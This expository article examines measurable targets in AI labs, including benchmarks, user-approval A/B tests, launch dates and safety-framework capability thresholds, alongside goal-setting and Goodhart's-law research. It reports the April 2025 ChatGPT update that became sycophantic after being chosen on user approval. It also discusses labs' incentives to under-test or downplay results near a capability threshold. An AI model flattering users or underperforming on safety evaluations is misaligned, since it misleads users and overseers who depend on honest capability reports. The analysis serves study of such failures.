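# Measurable targets inside AI labs and their side effects

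## What counts as a measurable target, and which ones AI labs use

A measurable target is a result that an organisation states in advance and expects its people to reach, usually with a number and a date. AI labs, the companies that train large AI models, use such targets to choose between versions of a product and to decide when to release them. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT that had scored well in trials with users, although some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later, and in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) it concluded that releasing the update had been the wrong decision.

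A complete target has four parts: a measure (what people count), a level (how much of it is enough), a deadline, and a consequence for meeting or missing it. OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to have one billion weekly active users by the end of 2025, which supplies the first three. It missed the target, though by July 2026, seven months after the deadline, ChatGPT was close to one billion, according to internal information that The Information obtained. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that this miss and several missed monthly sales targets fuelled worry inside the company about whether it could support its spending on computing infrastructure. The consequence was this worry rather than a written penalty, and outsiders know of it only because people talked to reporters. Lab targets often become public, but outsiders rarely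 learn what happens to the people who miss them.

The usual contrast to a measurable target is the instruction to "do your best", which sets no level that anyone could clearly fail to reach. Researchers on goal-setting mostly study specific, difficult goals, meaning goals with an exact standard that only a minority would reach with ordinary effort. *Goals Gone Wild*, a critical review of that research by Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues, gives the example of the Ford Pinto. In the late 1960s Lee Iacocca of Ford called for a car "under 2000 pounds and under $2,000", on sale in 1970. An engineer told to do their best on a small car would have had to weigh cost against safety. Iacocca defined success by weight, price and sale date, and did not include safety.

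### The targets in use

AI labs use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks in areas such as mathematics or programming, to score and compare AI models. They also run A/B tests, in which they give two versions of a product to different groups of users and compare how the groups respond. OpenAI runs its A/B tests on a small share of users before a full release, and looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two answers shown side by side, and patterns of use.

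Both tools yield proxy measures, which are easy to count and stand in for something that matters but is hard to count. OpenAI describes its pre-release test sets as a proxy for how useful a model is to its users. Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target, applies to such proxies.

| Target | Who sets it | Who measures it | What follows from meeting it |
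|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | Lab managers, often using a test that outsiders wrote | Mostly the lab, sometimes the benchmark's operators | The model moves closer to release, and the lab can advertise a lead |
| User approval and usage | Executives and product managers | The lab, from ratings, A/B tests and traffic | A version goes out to all users; the company can show investors growth |
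| Launch dates | Executives | Anyone, once the date is public | The product reaches the market on time |
| Capability thresholds | The lab, in its safety framework | Mostly the lab, with some outside testing | Costly duties: tighter security, restricted use or a halt |
| Research milestones | Lab leaders | The lab | A public announcement |
| Counts of staff AI use | Managers, or employees acting on their own | Internal dashboards | Rank among colleagues, and possibly a better review |

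In five of the six rows, the lab sets the target and does most of the measuring. Launch dates are the exception, because anyone can see when a product is late. Early in 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that an updated chat model would ship that week, as The Decoder reported. Such a promise combines a measure, a level and a deadline, but it doesn't specify how much checking the team must finish first.

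In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, says that OpenAI hired an audience-measurement firm in early 2023 to track how often people used the chatbot. OpenAI later bought the firm. Some of the company's researchers had not seen why usage should matter, but by April 2025 the share of people who came back each day or week had become an important measure. The article also describes how OpenAI chose between versions of that month's update. Engineers built many candidates, then tested the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety with users, whose reactions did much to determine which version OpenAI chose.

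The four parts were also incomplete in this case. OpenAI has not published a figure that the update had to reach. The implied level was "better than the alternatives", and the consequence was release. In an October 2025 memo, the company set a more exact goal of 5% more daily active users by the end of the year.

A lab can also make a goal more important without changing its numerical target. In Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025), OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, explained that the company's leaders have declared a "code red" several times, an instruction to drop lower-priority tasks and concentrate on one goal. The one in December 2025 came two weeks after Google released a model that outperformed OpenAI's best. Chen presented the practice as a way to focus effort, and neglecting other work is an explicit part of it.

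Research milestones give the lab the most discretion. In October 2025 Altman named two for OpenAI, an AI assistant working at the level of a research intern by September 2026 and a stronger system that could work as a researcher by March 2028, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* on 6 September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had reached the first. It defined a research intern as an AI system that does clearly specified research work under human direction, including tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition sets no success rate and no limit on how often a person may intervene. Both omissions matter because OpenAI also found that over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had involved at least one human intervention.

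Counts of staff AI use are the newest and loosest of these targets. They usually measure tokens, the small units of text that a model reads or writes and that companies use to bill for it; one token is about four characters. *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* (Munis, 2026) describes a leaderboard of the company's heaviest users, which an employee built independently and which included titles such as "Token Legend". A leaderboard has no deadline or fixed level to reach, and because the aim is to outrank colleagues, there is no point at which anyone has done enough. The consequences of ranking high or low are also vague. Meta had told staff that "AI-driven impact" would be a core expectation in 2026. This was not a token quota, but an employee might reasonably suspect a connection. Amazon told its staff that token counts would play no part in performance reviews,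 but several still worried that managers were watching, Fortune (2026) reported. By July 2026 the enthusiasm for high counts had fizzled out, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

### Levels to reach and limits to stay under

Five of the targets in the table are levels that a lab wants to reach, but a capability threshold is a measured level of model ability that a lab prefers not to reach. Reaching it brings a costly duty to strengthen safeguards or do further analysis. Labs set these thresholds in safety frameworks, which are published policies on which model abilities trigger which safeguards.

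OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability levels, High and Critical, in each of three fields: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level also needs them during development, and the framework calls for a halt to further development until OpenAI has specified what safeguards would be adequate. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision.

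Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, leaves the final decision to its chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models pose the same dangers anyway, the board and a separate trust must also approve. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version) concerns AI that speeds up AI research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if the company observes or expects a doubling of the rate of AI progress that is plausibly due in large part to automation. In the policy's example, a normal year brings three times the computing power and algorithms three times as efficient, so the effective scale of training grows 3 × 3 = 9 times. Doubled progress fits two such years into one, for growth of 9 × 9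 = 81 times. The doubling is defined exactly, but deciding whether a model has crossed the threshold still depends on judgement about what progress would have been without AI's help and about what to expect next.

A team has an incentive to measure high on a benchmark it wants to pass, for example by reporting its best run, and to measure low on a threshold it would rather not cross, for example by testing half-heartedly or counting an ambiguous result as below the threshold. Low measurements can also be unintentional. In October 2024, in a review of the first year under its policy, Anthropic disclosed that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step or keeping the best of several attempts. It judged the risk of a substantial underestimate to be low. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) determined that its model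 Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of the AI research threshold, but added that ruling this out was getting harder and took assessments "more subjective than we would like". It responded by writing a report on the risk of sabotage by the model regardless of that determination, which weakens the incentive to find that the model is below the threshold.

The temptation is stronger when crossing a threshold has more serious consequences for the company. Under the first version of Anthropic's policy, from 2023, those consequences could be severe. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next level. The February 2026 rewrite turned the strictest safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic would not promise to follow them alone.

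OpenAI's experience in August 2026 gives a rough idea of how much a capability threshold can slow a lab's work. On 7 August, preliminary evidence suggested that Astra, then unreleased, might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, and the company confined it to more secure research environments. In the following week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning (training by reward) on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. Allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall, OpenAI reported. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold, partly because of a security incident in July. The threshold therefore does not account for the whole delay. Within weeks, OpenAI (2026) released GPT-6 Astra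 and declared it the company's first model at the Critical level. The declaration shows that labs do sometimes report against their apparent interest, though it did not keep the product off the market.

The same ability can be a target in one document and a limit in another. A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for self-improvement if its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. This definition is close to the research intern in OpenAI's milestone, although a model could meet one without the other. The company therefore has reason to be lenient when judging whether a model has reached the milestone, but to demand stronger evidence before concluding that it has reached the limit.

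Safety frameworks contain ordinary targets too. Anthropic's policy requires a public roadmap of safety goals, which the company calls "ambitious, yet achievable", and the company grades its own progress. By April 2026 it had reported meeting two of the goals. One was to launch ambitious research projects. Anthropic then replaced that goal with more detailed ones for the projects themselves, which was sensible because starting a project is much easier than finishing it.

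### Three grades of evidence

The best evidence that a target had a harmful side effect comes from an experiment. Researchers randomly give some people a target and tell the rest to do their best, so any difference between the groups beyond what chance would produce must come from the target. Ordóñez and colleagues cite a 2004 study by Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma in which people with a specific, challenging goal were more likely to misreport their performance than people without one. The effect was strongest when people fell just short of the target. Such experiments can establish that targets cause cheating under the conditions of the study, but not how common cheating is among engineers whose colleagues can inspect their work.

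A weaker grade of evidence covers side effects that an organisation has admitted or measured. In the early 1990s the American retailer Sears gave its car-repair staff a sales quota of $147 an hour, and staff across the company overcharged customers and made unnecessary repairs. Its chairman, Edward Brennan, conceded that the goal-setting process had "created an environment where mistakes did occur". Ordóñez and colleagues read this as an acknowledgement that the quota had led staff to deceive customers, which goes further than Brennan's words. Admissions are more credible because they are embarrassing, but the company chooses the wording, and nobody can rerun the same years without the quota. It is also hard to isolate a cause in company measurements. OpenAI found that its researchers ran more experiments each as they used more AI agents in 2026, but noted that its computing power had also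 grown significantly.

Allegations by insiders or litigants are the weakest grade of evidence. Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some with the company's approval and others anonymously for fear of losing their jobs. Insiders know things that companies don't publish, but each sees only part of a decision, and plaintiffs write complaints to win a case. Several independent accounts that agree are much stronger evidence than one.

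Grades apply to individual claims rather than to sources. OpenAI has admitted that testers had doubts about the April 2025 update. Four employees said that users of the favoured version were more likely to return daily and that this counted in its favour. OpenAI does list usage patterns among the things its A/B tests examine.

AI labs routinely run randomised trials, the strongest grade of evidence, on their users. But no frontier lab (a developer of the most capable models) appears to have published a trial that randomly assigned a target to some of its own teams and not to others. Any claim that a particular target changed how a lab's staff behaved therefore has to rest on admissions, company measurements, testimony, and experiments on people who work elsewhere.

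## Why a target should help, and why it should distort

Edwin Locke and Gary Latham, the psychologists who developed goal-setting theory, identify four ways a specific, difficult goal improves performance. It directs attention to the work that serves it, increases effort, keeps people at the task for longer, and leads them to look for a better method when the usual one won't be enough. For example, an engineer who must cut a chatbot's response time by 30% before March will put this ahead of other work, keep going after a first fix has saved only 10%, and eventually try something different, such as a smaller model. A colleague told to make the chatbot as fast as they can might stop at 10% and reasonably claim to have done their best.

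Ordóñez and colleagues, who criticize the practice, accept that hundreds of experiments on four continents support the basic effect. They quote Locke and Latham's claim that performance rises linearly with the difficulty of the goal, as long as the person is committed to the goal, can reach it and has no conflicting goals. Feedback also matters, because people can't adjust their effort or method without knowing how far they have to go. The effect is weaker on complex tasks, where finding the right approach matters more than trying hard. For work that people don't yet know how to do, Locke and Latham recommend a learning goal, which is to find a certain number of ways to do the task instead of reaching a set result.

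Several of these conditions are hard to meet in AI labs. Research is complex, often nobody knows whether a goal is achievable, and a team that must launch in May may also have to finish its safety testing first.

A goal can do harm in the same way it helps, by directing attention. If the engineer spends an extra hour on response time, that hour is taken from other work, perhaps from checking whether the faster chatbot makes more mistakes. The organisation gains only if the hour is worth more in its new use than in its old one. Economists have a way to calculate this that goal-setting theory lacks.

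### Measured and unmeasured work

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, tried to explain why so many employers pay a fixed wage even when they have good measures of output. One example was paying teachers by their students' test scores. Supporters expected this to make teachers work harder, while opponents expected teachers to drop curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills on the test. In the model, a worker divides effort among several tasks, the employer can measure only some of them, and pay rises with the measured result. Pay therefore affects both how hard people work and which tasks they work on.

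An example with invented numbers makes the mechanism visible. Call the measured effort a1 and the unmeasured effort a2. The worker's cost of effort is (a1² + a2²)/2 + 0.5·a1·a2. The squares mean that each extra unit of a task is more tiring than the last, and the final term means that work on either task makes the other more tiring. The worker earns a reward of b for each unit of a1. Nobody pays for a2, but the worker cares about it, and values each unit at 1. The worker keeps adding effort to each task until the last unit is worth exactly what it costs:

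b = a1 + 0.5·a2 and 1 = a2 + 0.5·a1

These two equations give a1 = (4b − 2)/3 and a2 = (4 − 2b)/3.

| Reward b | Measured effort a1 | Unmeasured effort a2 | Value if a1 + a2 | Value if a1 + 3·a2 | Cost of effort to the worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 2.67 | 0.67 |
| 1.6 | 1.47 | 0.27 | 1.73 | 2.27 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Raising b by 1 adds 4/3 to measured effort and removes 2/3 from unmeasured effort, so the stronger reward helps the organisation only if a unit of unmeasured work is worth less than two units of measured work. An organisation that values both kinds of work equally therefore gets more from the stronger reward, while one that values unmeasured work three times as highly gets less. But the strain on the worker rises faster than the value of the work, so even the first organisation is better off with the reward of 1 if it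 has to compensate staff for the extra strain.

The worker cares about the unmeasured task as much in the last row as in the first. On this account, a stronger incentive to do other work is enough to make a worker neglect a task, even if the worker is honest and no less conscientious than before.

How the reward affects unmeasured work depends on the 0.5 in the cost formula. If it were zero, the two tasks would not compete, and the reward would not change unmeasured effort. If it were negative, work on one task would make the other easier, and rewarding the measured task would raise effort on both. People who disagree about a particular target are often disagreeing about this number. A programming benchmark may push a team to fix faults that also bother ordinary users, so the target improves work it doesn't measure. But safety testing in the last week before a launch competes with the launch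 for the same people and days.

Holmstrom and Milgrom proved a stronger result for cases where the unmeasured part of a job is essential. A homeowner can easily measure whether a builder finishes on time, but not whether the builder is courteous or attentive to detail. If the job is worthless without these unmeasured qualities, and the builder can move effort freely between them and punctuality, any bonus for punctuality pulls all the effort to punctuality. The homeowner then does best to pay a flat fee. The proof assumes that people willingly do a certain amount of work without a bonus, which seems fair for most professionals.

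They also derived a remedy for employers who can separate the tasks, which is to give the easily measured ones to one person and the rest to another, and to offer strong incentives only to the first person. For a lab, this is a reason to have safety testers who don't share the launch team's deadline.

Few labs are likely to pay staff for each benchmark point, so b has to stand for promotion, praise or a manager's attention, which are much harder to observe than a commission. Also, in the model every unit of measured work earns the same reward, whereas a target gives one level special importance.

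### Just short of the line

Heath et al. (1999), in *Goals as reference points*, explained how that level affects the people aiming at it. They used prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. Collins, in *Reference dependence*, reproduces one of Heath et al.'s problems. Sally and Trish usually do 25 sit-ups. One day Sally sets a goal of 31 and Trish a goal of 39. Both manage 35, which is a gain for Sally but a loss for Trish, because each judges the result against her own goal.

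Heath et al. argued that two more features of prospect theory apply to goals. Under loss aversion, a shortfall hurts more than an equal surplus pleases. Under diminishing sensitivity, each further step away from the goal matters less than the one before.

*The Dark Side of Goal Setting* (Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma, 2002) uses these features to predict when people will cheat. Suppose a team has a goal of 90 points on a test, a surplus is worth its square root, and a shortfall hurts by twice its square root. Moving from 89 to 90 is then worth 2, moving from 90 to 91 is worth 1, and moving from 81 to 82 is worth only 0.34. A team at 89 can reach the goal by inventing one point, for a benefit of 2. A team at 81 has to invent nine, for a benefit of 6, or 0.67 per point. If the risk and guilt of each invented point subtract between 0.67 and 2 from that benefit, only the team at 89 cheats.

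A bonus for reaching 90 would also lead people who narrowly miss the target to cheat more, because adding one false point to an 89 would earn as much money as adding nine to an 81. Near-miss cheating therefore supports the reference-point account only when people have nothing to gain except reaching the goal. Schweitzer and colleagues tested goals both with and without a reward.

Loss aversion is the more disputed of the two features. Higgins, Kanze and colleagues (2018), in *The Loss of Loss Aversion*, reviewed evidence that people are sometimes more sensitive to positive outcomes than to negative ones. The near-miss prediction does not depend on loss aversion, however. If shortfalls and surpluses counted equally in the example, the team at 89 would still gain 1 from its single false point, compared with 0.33 per point for the team at 81. Higgins and colleagues also suggest that people may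 use several reference points at once. This is a bigger problem for the prediction, because a team at 89 that scored 85 last month may feel that it is doing well.

The theory also implies that people have less reason to continue once they have passed a goal. Ordóñez and colleagues cite a study of New York cab drivers with a daily earnings goal, who reached it sooner on rainy days and then went home.

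Results can cluster at a target even when nobody cheats. Allen, Dechow and colleagues, in *Reference-Dependent Preferences*, examined 9,524,071 marathon finishing times and found that they bunch at round numbers such as four hours. Runners plan for these times and adjust their effort near the finish, and prizes or qualifying standards don't explain the pattern. People also reach targets by trying again. *Round Numbers as Goals* reports that American high-school students are more likely to retake the SAT, a university admissions test, when they have scored just below a round number. A cluster at a target shows that people care about reaching it, but only other evidence can show how they did so.

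The same reasoning applies in reverse to a limit, such as a capability threshold. Suppose the limit is 50, a lab values avoiding the duties that come with reaching it at 6, and each point it takes off a result adds risk and guilt that it weighs at 2. A lab whose honest result is 50 or 51 gains by reporting 49. At 52 it breaks even, and at 53 or more it does better to report the true result. Reported results should therefore cluster just under the limit and be scarce just over it.

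A lab can also create this pattern without reporting a false number. If a model's true ability lies exactly at the limit, random error puts half of all test results below it and half above. Testers who accept any result below the limit, but repeat the test once when the result is above it, will end with a result below the limit 75% of the time, because half of the first tests and half of the repeats fall below it. A team gets the same advantage with a target it wants to reach if it repeats only the tests that miss the target.

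Such clusters will be hard to see in AI labs. Allen and colleagues had millions of results, while a lab tests a few models a year against its thresholds, and some thresholds depend more on judgement than on a score. It is more practical to ask whether testers examine a result under the limit as closely as one over it.

### Goodhart's and Campbell's laws

Goodhart's law comes from central banking. *Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart, 1984) describes the troubled results of a new approach to monetary policy that the British authorities adopted in 1971. Economists had found steady relationships between the quantity of money and the rest of the economy, and central banks tried to base policy on them. In a first-person account that a blog reposted as *goodharts law* (2018), Goodhart recalls that some breakdown was to be expected after the oil shock and other upheavals of 1973–74, but he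 was struck that the breakdowns seemed worst for the measures the authorities had chosen as targets. He remarked at a conference in Sydney in 1975, intending it as a joke, that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

McIntyre (2000) reports the usual explanation, which is that financial institutions can easily invent new kinds of asset, so when the authorities restrict one kind of money, business moves to another. *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics* reports later evidence that fits this explanation. In a comparison of developed economies from 1985, the measure of money that each country targeted behaved differently from the measures it did not target.

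The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the familiar version of Goodhart's law, that any measure stops being a good one once people aim at it, when discussing audits of British universities in 1997. Her version is broader and more absolute than Goodhart's remark. He described a tendency for a relationship between two quantities to break down when an authority puts pressure on it.

Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied how governments evaluate social programmes, wrote in the mid-1970s that the more an indicator counts in decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will distort the process it is supposed to monitor. Pressure to raise a police force's clearance rate, the share of crimes it solves, can cause both of these separate harms. Officers corrupt the number if they don't record a complaint until they have solved the case. They corrupt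 both the number and justice if they offer a burglar a lighter sentence for confessing to many old burglaries, some of which the burglar may not have committed.

Campbell admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal. One of his examples came from Chicago, where elaborate safeguards surrounded the counting of votes and very few surrounded the census, yet people trusted the census more. He argued that this was because jobs, money and power had always depended on votes, while until recently little had depended on the census. By the same logic, a benchmark that plays no part in releases or advertising should be more trustworthy than a famous one.

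### Luck, neglect and gaming

People invoke Goodhart's law for at least three different things, which call for different remedies.

A top score can overstate ability even when nobody cheats, because part of it may be luck. Suppose job candidates' true abilities average 70 points, ability and test error vary by equal amounts, and both follow a bell curve. If the top candidate scores 84, on average half of the 14 points above the mean is ability and half is luck, so the candidate should score about 77 on a fresh test. The same thing happens when a lab publishes the best of many versions of a model. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this regressional Goodhart, after a classification by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, and describes it as apparently the easiest form to beat, because anyone who knows how noisy the test is can discount the lead in advance.

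The discount works less well when errors are occasionally enormous. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that the outcome depends on how common extreme gaps between the measure and the true goal are. Pushing the measure ever higher becomes useless for the goal under what they call the weak law, and harmful under the strong law. Intuitively, when huge errors are more common than huge talent, the highest scores are mostly due to error. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the assumption that the error is unrelated to the goal and found the same kind of effect where extremes of both are rare. So mild selection on a decent measure is usually safe, and the danger grows with the pressure and with the size of the worst errors.

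Neglect is the case Holmstrom and Milgrom describe. The measured result is real and will hold up on a fresh test, but work that the score leaves out has got worse. Checking the score again will never reveal this, so someone has to look at the unmeasured work itself, or protect it by giving it to other people.

Gaming means deliberately raising the number in ways that don't serve the goal. Ordóñez and colleagues separate cheating by unethical methods from misreporting. A lab that trained a model on the answers to a test would be using an unethical method, though the score would accurately count the model's correct answers. A lab that reported a score the model never achieved would be misreporting. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) retells a case of the first kind from colonial Hanoi, where the authorities paid a bounty for rat tails and rat catchers cut off the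 tails, then released the rats to breed. Every tail was genuine, so an audit that counted tails would have found nothing wrong.

If a score falls on fresh questions, the original score may have come from luck or gaming. Luck alone can't explain a fall much larger than the test's known error and the number of attempts would produce. Establishing intent usually also takes documents or testimony.

### Predictions to test

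1. Specific, difficult goals raise measured performance above "do your best", but the advantage shrinks or reverses on complex tasks that people don't yet know how to do.
2. Stronger pressure on a measured task reduces unmeasured work when both need the same hours, and does little harm, or even helps, when progress on one makes the other easier.
3. This neglect is smaller where the unmeasured work belongs to separate people who don't share the target.
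4. False reports are most common just short of a target, even when no money depends on reaching it.
5. Reported results cluster just under a limit, and testers repeat or question results above the limit more often than results below it.
6. The best of many scores falls on a fresh test even when everyone has been honest, and a fall much larger than chance allows points to gaming.
7. A measure becomes less trustworthy as more money, status or power comes to depend on it.

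## Controlled experiments on performance and attention

Researchers have tested the first of these predictions, that a specific, difficult goal raises performance, far more often than the others. Results vary between experiments, so the best estimates come from meta-analyses, which average results across many studies.

### How much a goal adds

Mento, Steel and Karren (1987), in *A Meta-Analytic Study of the Effects of Goal Setting on Task Performance*, combined 49 studies with 5,844 participants. Each study compared a specific, difficult goal with a vague goal, an instruction to do one's best, or no goal. The average effect was d = 0.44, where d is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. If results follow a bell curve, the average person with a specific, difficult goal performed better than about 67% of the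 comparison group. Difficult goals also led to better performance than easy ones, with an average effect of d = 0.58 across 70 studies.

Mento and colleagues estimate that a specific, difficult goal raises output by about 8.9%. They convert each effect size (d) to a percentage by multiplying it by 20%, which assumes that one standard deviation is worth a fifth of average output. A standard deviation would be worth more in a job where the best people produce several times as much as the weakest. If it were worth half of average output, the same d would mean a gain of 22%.

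Goals may not have the same effect in an AI lab as in laboratory experiments. The average effect (d) was 0.57 in laboratories but only 0.35 in workplaces and other field settings. Of the five study features that Mento and colleagues considered together, setting was the only one that reliably predicted the size of the effect. Three of the 49 studies covered staff broadly similar to those of an AI lab. The effect was 0.45 among 132 scientists and engineers, 0.24 among 70 engineers, and 0.12 among 101 leaders of research and development teams. All three are below the laboratory average, but three results that vary this much can't establish whether technical staff respond less to goals than other people do.

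In three studies with a total of 170 participants, everyone had a specific, difficult goal, but only some received feedback on how they were doing. The effect size of feedback on performance was 0.87, about twice that of the goal itself. Letting people help set their own goals had an effect size of only 0.20 across six studies, which Mento and colleagues considered inconclusive.

Older meta-analyses included some correlational studies, in which researchers only observed who had goals and who performed well, and relied mainly on published work, which tends to leave out disappointing results. For *Unique Effects of Setting Goals on Behavior Change*, Epton, Currie and Armitage (2017) therefore accepted only randomised trials, searched for unpublished ones, and required that the comparison group receive the same treatment apart from the goal. Across 141 papers and 16,523 participants, the average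 effect was 0.34. The trials covered goals of every kind, in fields from schoolwork to health, so the lower figure doesn't necessarily mean that earlier researchers overestimated the effect of difficult goals at work.

Epton and colleagues also found that goals worked better when they were difficult, set publicly and shared by a group. OpenAI's research-intern milestone had all three features. However, Epton and colleagues were comparing different trials, which may have differed in other ways too.

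Group goals matter in AI labs because teams do much of the work. Kleingeld, van Mierlo and Arends (2011), in *The effect of goal setting on group performance*, combined 23 results and found that groups with specific, difficult goals outperformed groups with nonspecific ones by 0.80 standard deviations, plus or minus 0.35.

The most recent meta-analysis, *The performance and psychological effects of goal setting in sport* (Williamson, Swann and colleagues, 2022), includes 27 of the 17,841 articles screened. Process goals, which concern how an athlete carries out a skill rather than the score or the win, had the largest effect on performance, at 1.36. An effect this large from so few studies calls for caution, and practising a known skill has little in common with searching for a new one, as researchers do.

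| Meta-analysis | Comparison | Evidence | d | Share of the comparison group that the average person or group with the goal outperforms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mento and colleagues | Specific, difficult goal against "do your best", a vague goal or none | 49 studies | 0.44 | 67% |
| Mento and colleagues | Difficult goal against easy goal | 70 studies | 0.58 | 72% |
| Kleingeld and colleagues | Specific, difficult group goal against nonspecific group goal | 23 results | 0.80 | 79% |
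| Epton and colleagues | Any goal against the same treatment without it | 384 results | 0.34 | 63% |
| Williamson and colleagues | Process goals in sport | Some of 27 studies | 1.36 | 91% |

### When people still have to learn the task

A task is more complex when reaching the goal takes more separate acts and decisions. According to Epton and colleagues, a 1987 meta-analysis by Wood, Mento and Locke found that goals improved individuals' performance less on more complex tasks. Kleingeld and colleagues did not find the same decline in groups. Epton and colleagues suggest that a group can combine its members' abilities, so a team may manage a task that would overwhelm one person. The experiments on complexity below mostly tested people working alone, so they may overstate how much complexity matters for a team of engineers.

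The best-known of these experiments used a simulation of air traffic control. Kanfer and Ackerman (1988), in *Ability/Motivation Interactions in Complex Skill*, reasoned that people have limited attention. Beginners need nearly all of it to learn the rules, and checking progress against a goal uses some of it. With practice the task takes less attention, leaving more for the goal. Kanfer and Ackerman therefore expected a goal to do little good, or even harm, if it came early, and to help if it came later.

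Across three experiments, 1,010 US Air Force trainees had to land planes on four runways. A new plane arrived every seven seconds, and six rules governed where and when it could land, depending on its type, the wind and the state of the runway. Trainees earned 50 points for each landing, and lost 10 for each broken rule and 100 for each crash. Every trainee completed ten trials of ten minutes.

In the first experiment, 149 trainees received a goal of 1,900 points for each of the second, third and fourth trials, and 167 were told to do their best. About one trainee in ten could be expected to reach the goal, which required at least 38 landings; trainees had averaged about nine in the opening trial. Over the remaining nine trials, the two groups did not differ significantly in landings or errors. Trainees with the goal doubted they could reach it, predicted they would score about 1,600, and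 rarely used a key that showed their progress towards it. By the last trial, the more able trainees who had received the goal were ahead of equally able trainees who hadn't, but Kanfer and Ackerman looked for this difference only after finding no overall effect.

The second experiment moved the goal to the fifth, sixth and seventh trials and raised it to 2,200 points. The 142 trainees given this goal improved faster than those told only to do their best, whether their ability was high or low. This fits the theory, but the comparison is imperfect because the do-your-best trainees came from the first experiment, and Kanfer and Ackerman assigned conditions to whole training units rather than to individuals.

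Other researchers usually describe this work more dramatically. Seijts, Latham and colleagues (2004), in *Goal Setting and Goal Orientation*, describe Kanfer and Ackerman's 1989 journal article as showing that a specific, high goal lowered the performance of people who still lacked the skill. In the first two experiments of the 1988 report, the early goal produced no overall benefit and no detectable overall harm. These results are better evidence that the timing of a goal matters than that goals damage complex work. For a team that has just switched to an unfamiliar training method, the practical advice would be to wait before setting a target score.

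Seijts and colleagues tested another solution, changing what the goal was about. They had 170 business students run a simulated mobile-phone company, which began with 7% of the market, for 13 rounds that each represented a year. Students made decisions in ten areas, such as prices, advertising and alliances, and could buy information about the industry and its customers. After the eighth year the government deregulated the industry, and strategies that had worked well became less effective.

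Some students had to do their best to gain market share. Others had an outcome goal of reaching 21% of the market. The rest had a learning goal of identifying and implementing at least six strategies for gaining market share.

| Goal | Students | Average market share | Market share in the final year | Students who reached 21% | Average time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do your best | 59 | 6.7% | 7.5% | 6 | 95 minutes |
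| Reach 21% of the market | 61 | 6.3% | 6.4% | 1 | 91 minutes |
| Find and use six strategies | 50 | 9.3% | 11.1% | 8 | 102 minutes |

Only one of the 61 students with the outcome goal of reaching 21% did so, compared with eight of the 50 with the learning goal of finding strategies. Students with the outcome goal did no better on average than those who tried to do their best, and the small gap could easily be chance. The advantage of the learning goal over "do your best" was equivalent to a d of about 0.47, similar to the usual benefit of a specific goal on simpler tasks. Students with the learning goal also bought more information and felt more committed to their goal than those with the outcome goal.

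Part of this advantage may have come from a hint in the instructions. The simulation rewarded players for using more of the strategies that worked, and only students with the learning goal were advised to think about strategies and given a number of them to aim for. A manager who sets a learning goal for a research team usually can't know how many good approaches exist, or whether any do.

Earlier work suggests that learning goals help only when people still have something to learn. According to Seijts and colleagues, Winters and Latham found in 1996 that an outcome goal led to better performance than "do your best" on a straightforward task. On a task that required new knowledge, "do your best" worked better than an outcome goal, and a learning goal worked better than both. On tasks people could already do, a learning goal lowered performance because they looked for methods they didn't need.

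The advantage of learning goals also seems to depend on people working alone. *Goal Setting in Teams* describes an experiment in which 80 teams of four ran a command-and-control simulation. Teams with a specific learning goal performed worse than teams with an outcome goal and teams told only to learn as much as they could. The gap widened when the task became more complex. Poorer coordination explained the result, which makes sense if each member tries new strategies while teammates depend on that member to act predictably. Anyone who wants to replace a lab's outcome targets with learning goals would have to account for this finding, since it comes from teams facing a complex task.

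### Goals that few can reach

Managers often favour stretch goals, which are too difficult to reach just by working somewhat harder or better. Supporters point to companies that set such goals and prospered. Gary, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Stretch Goals and the Distribution of Organizational Performance*, object that these examples leave out companies that set similar goals and failed. They ran two experiments in which participants managed a start-up airline, deciding on aircraft purchases, hiring, fares and marketing spending. An airline that grew faster than it could train staff would offer worse service and lose customers.

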